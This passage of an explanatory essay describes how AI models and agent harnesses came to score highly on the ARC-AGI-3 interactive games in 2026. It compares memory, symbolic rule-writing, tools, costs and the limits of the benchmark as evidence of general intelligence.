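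Some later experiments gave their agents useful hints. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) told its agents in the prompt that the games were deterministic and that later levels usually build on earlier ones, which the human testers had to work out. OpenAI's two settings, by contrast, contain no information about the games. People also keep their memories between moves, so a test that erases a model's reasoning is arguably unfair.

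### Models that write down the rules as a program

Other developers went further and made models work out the rules explicitly. *Schema* describes a harness of that name in which a model first identifies which groups of cells are objects and which of their properties matter. The model then writes a program that predicts how the screen will change after each action, and checks the predictions against all observations so far. When a prediction is wrong, it revises the program. Once the program works, the model can use it to search for a winning sequence of moves without taking any actions in the game.

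This procedure addresses all three spring failures. A model that has seen one key turn a container and another apply paint has to include both facts in the same program. If it mistakes the game for Breakout, its program will soon predict something that doesn't happen. A lucky win is also less likely to mislead the model, because a wrong theory about clicking should fail as soon as a click has an unpredicted effect.

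In Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, the Schema harness reached about 99% with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 13.3% in the standard harness. The comparison slightly favors Schema because when a game scored below 80, the team reran it with a stronger model or a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result.

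All these scores are for the public games, which are easier than the private ones and can be studied by anybody. To make this point, the Foundation released a harness that scores 100% on them by replaying moves that people made. Schema doesn't replay moves, but its designers could see what kinds of game it would face. The private games are a better test of whether a system can cope with something its makers haven't seen.

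### GPT-6 Astra and the December results

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did extremely well on the private games too. The Foundation tested it in its standard harness and in what it calls a provider adapter, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction, much like OpenAI's settings. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for different levels of reasoning effort:

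| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

More reasoning generally helped a great deal in the standard harness but hardly mattered with the adapter, presumably because the model didn't need to work the game out again at every turn.

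In the bottom row, reasoning was turned off, so Astra should have had no hidden reasoning for the adapter to keep, but its score still rose from 35.2% to 96.7%. Most of that gain must therefore have come from something else, probably keeping or summarizing more of the conversation. Oddly, Astra scored higher in the standard harness with no reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model without hidden reasoning writes more of its reasoning in its replies, which the standard harness does carry forward.

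With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Once a leading model understood a game's mechanics, it generally played about as efficiently as a person or better. The Foundation had expected even an AI that could solve the games to need much more exploration than people.

The baseline includes only people who completed a level, so beating it is harder than beating the average tester. But the testers earned a bonus for solving games and no bonus for using fewer actions, so they may have pressed keys freely to save time, whereas a model can think at length before each move.

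Later models scored higher. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports the results the Foundation published on 4 December. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter, the first model to do so, and 70.3% in the standard harness. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% in the standard harness. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest in the standard harness, at 81.2%.

The Foundation's competition is stricter, requiring entries to run offline on limited hardware. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%, but nobody has yet claimed its $700,000 grand prize.

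### Which explanation fits the rise

Better models account for much of the improvement. In the standard harness, which provides no tools, scores on the private games rose from 0.43% for GPT-5.5 to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 62.7% for Astra. Stronger models also do better with a harness that assists them. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes a harness in which the model builds a working simulation of each game and keeps notes from one game to the next. With this harness, GPT-5.5 scored 50.2% on the public games and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1%.

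The reason the models improved is harder to establish. By September the format had been public for months, and developers could have trained on thousands of similar games, as the Foundation thinks happened with the puzzles. A model with that much practice would still have to discover the rules of each private game, but it would already know the format, for example that the first level is a tutorial. AdA showed that practice with many sets of rules can teach a system to discover new ones, so such training might remedy brittleness. But it would also make the games a weaker test of how a model copes with situations its developers haven't prepared it for.

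Memory explains most of the difference between the two columns of Astra's results. It mattered even at the launch. Symbolica's *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a score of 36.08% on the public games with Opus 4.6, which scored about 0.2% by itself. In Symbolica's system, one copy of the model directs the work without playing, while others play and send back short summaries, so the record never grows too long. But memory isn't enough for a weaker model. With similar settings, Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games, while Astra scored over 98% on the harder private ones.

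Tools can raise the scores of models that do poorly without them. NVIDIA reports that AVO, another of its agent systems, took Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100%. Astra didn't need such help to solve the games, but it made good use of a programming environment when it had one. In tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat, one to predict where the patrols would go, and one to compare its predictions with what it saw. This resembles how DreamCoder builds a library, except that Astra did it within a single game.

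The remaining explanation is that the successful systems use explicit symbolic models, in which separate symbols stand for objects, properties and rules. Schema requires such models. Astra did something similar without being required to, even in the standard harness, where it could choose what to write in its notes. In the game s5i5, clicking certain cells lengthens, shortens or turns coloured parts. One of Astra's notes, "9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)", records where to click for each operation. Another was a plan, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", in which the first number in each step is a colour.

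These notes come close to what Mitchell thought AI lacked. The grid contains only coloured cells, and nobody told Astra that some of them formed parts with lengths or that others worked as controls. It invented names for the operations and combined them into plans, much as an agent with options plans in larger steps. The notes are therefore good evidence against the premise that wider training can't teach a model to form new descriptions. They don't prove that the notation caused Astra's success, because a model that understands a game well will probably write clear notes about it anyway.

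Other evidence suggests that a harness doesn't have to require a symbolic model. PRO-LONG, a harness by Alexis Fox and colleagues that won first place among the competition's papers, keeps a complete record of the game, which the model can search with code. According to Strands Agents, it matched the scores of Schema and a similar system while using 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer tokens, the word fragments that models process. This is only partial evidence that memory helps, because a model that can write code may build its own symbolic model of the game anyway. Astra, for example, wrote its programs for tu93 in PRO-LONG.

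Purely symbolic programs have done less well so far. Nicky Case and Nora Danger built one called AlexNot, which looks for short programs that reproduce a puzzle's examples. Their paper *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* reports that it solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a tiny fraction of a cent each. Combined with the neural system that had won the 2025 competition with 24%, it reached 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard. The two approaches evidently solve somewhat different puzzles, but both fall far short of the best current systems.

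Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, argues that no single component explains a top score. His system scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 competition's public leaderboard with a compressed open model on one graphics card. The system tests its ideas about a game with short series of actions, and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas, and reusable programs. Nobody trained it on the test games, so it can learn about them only through these files and its current conversation.

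Frieder is probably right about systems like his, which have to fit a large model onto modest hardware and make up for its weaknesses. But in the results for Astra, a strong model with an adequate memory was enough, even without tools or an imposed method. The more elaborate harnesses seem to make weaker models do what stronger ones do unprompted, such as keep track of what they have ruled out and test a theory before relying on it.

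The games offer less support for analogy as a remedy. In the spring, models spontaneously compared the games with others they knew, and the comparisons usually misled them. Schema and Astra differ by describing a game in terms of its own parts and checking the description against what happens. An analogy could still suggest which description to try first, and Gentner never claimed that a good match guarantees a true conclusion.

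### How far the results carry over

The games are still much simpler than most unfamiliar situations. They are deterministic, so the same actions from the same starting point always have the same result. A single observation can therefore refute a rule for good, whereas a doctor who sees one patient recover can't be sure that the drug was responsible. The games are also closed-ended, in that each has a solution and a player knows it has won a level when the next one begins. ARC Prize acknowledges both limits and does not regard Astra's result as proof of human-level general intelligence.

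Two other features make the games easier. Nothing changes while the player thinks, whereas a robotaxi at a dark traffic light has to decide what to do while traffic keeps moving. Mistakes also do little harm, since pressing an unknown key to see what it does uses only one action, and a player who loses can restart the level. In a hospital or on a road, a system would have to learn what its actions do without trying the dangerous ones.

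Astra also cost about 27 times as much per game as the human testers. Its 99.9% score cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games, while the testers received roughly $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses. The standard harness cost even more, at $26,098 for a score of 62.7%, because the model had to redo so much of its thinking.

This gap may not last. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system that scored 99.0% on the 25 public games by writing a program that models each game's rules and using it to plan. The run cost $400, or $16 per game, which is already close to what the testers earned, though the system played easier games.

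The Foundation is working on ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to launch in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, the test will focus on tasks that require new ideas. It is not yet clear how a test could establish that an idea is new to a model trained on most of what people have written.
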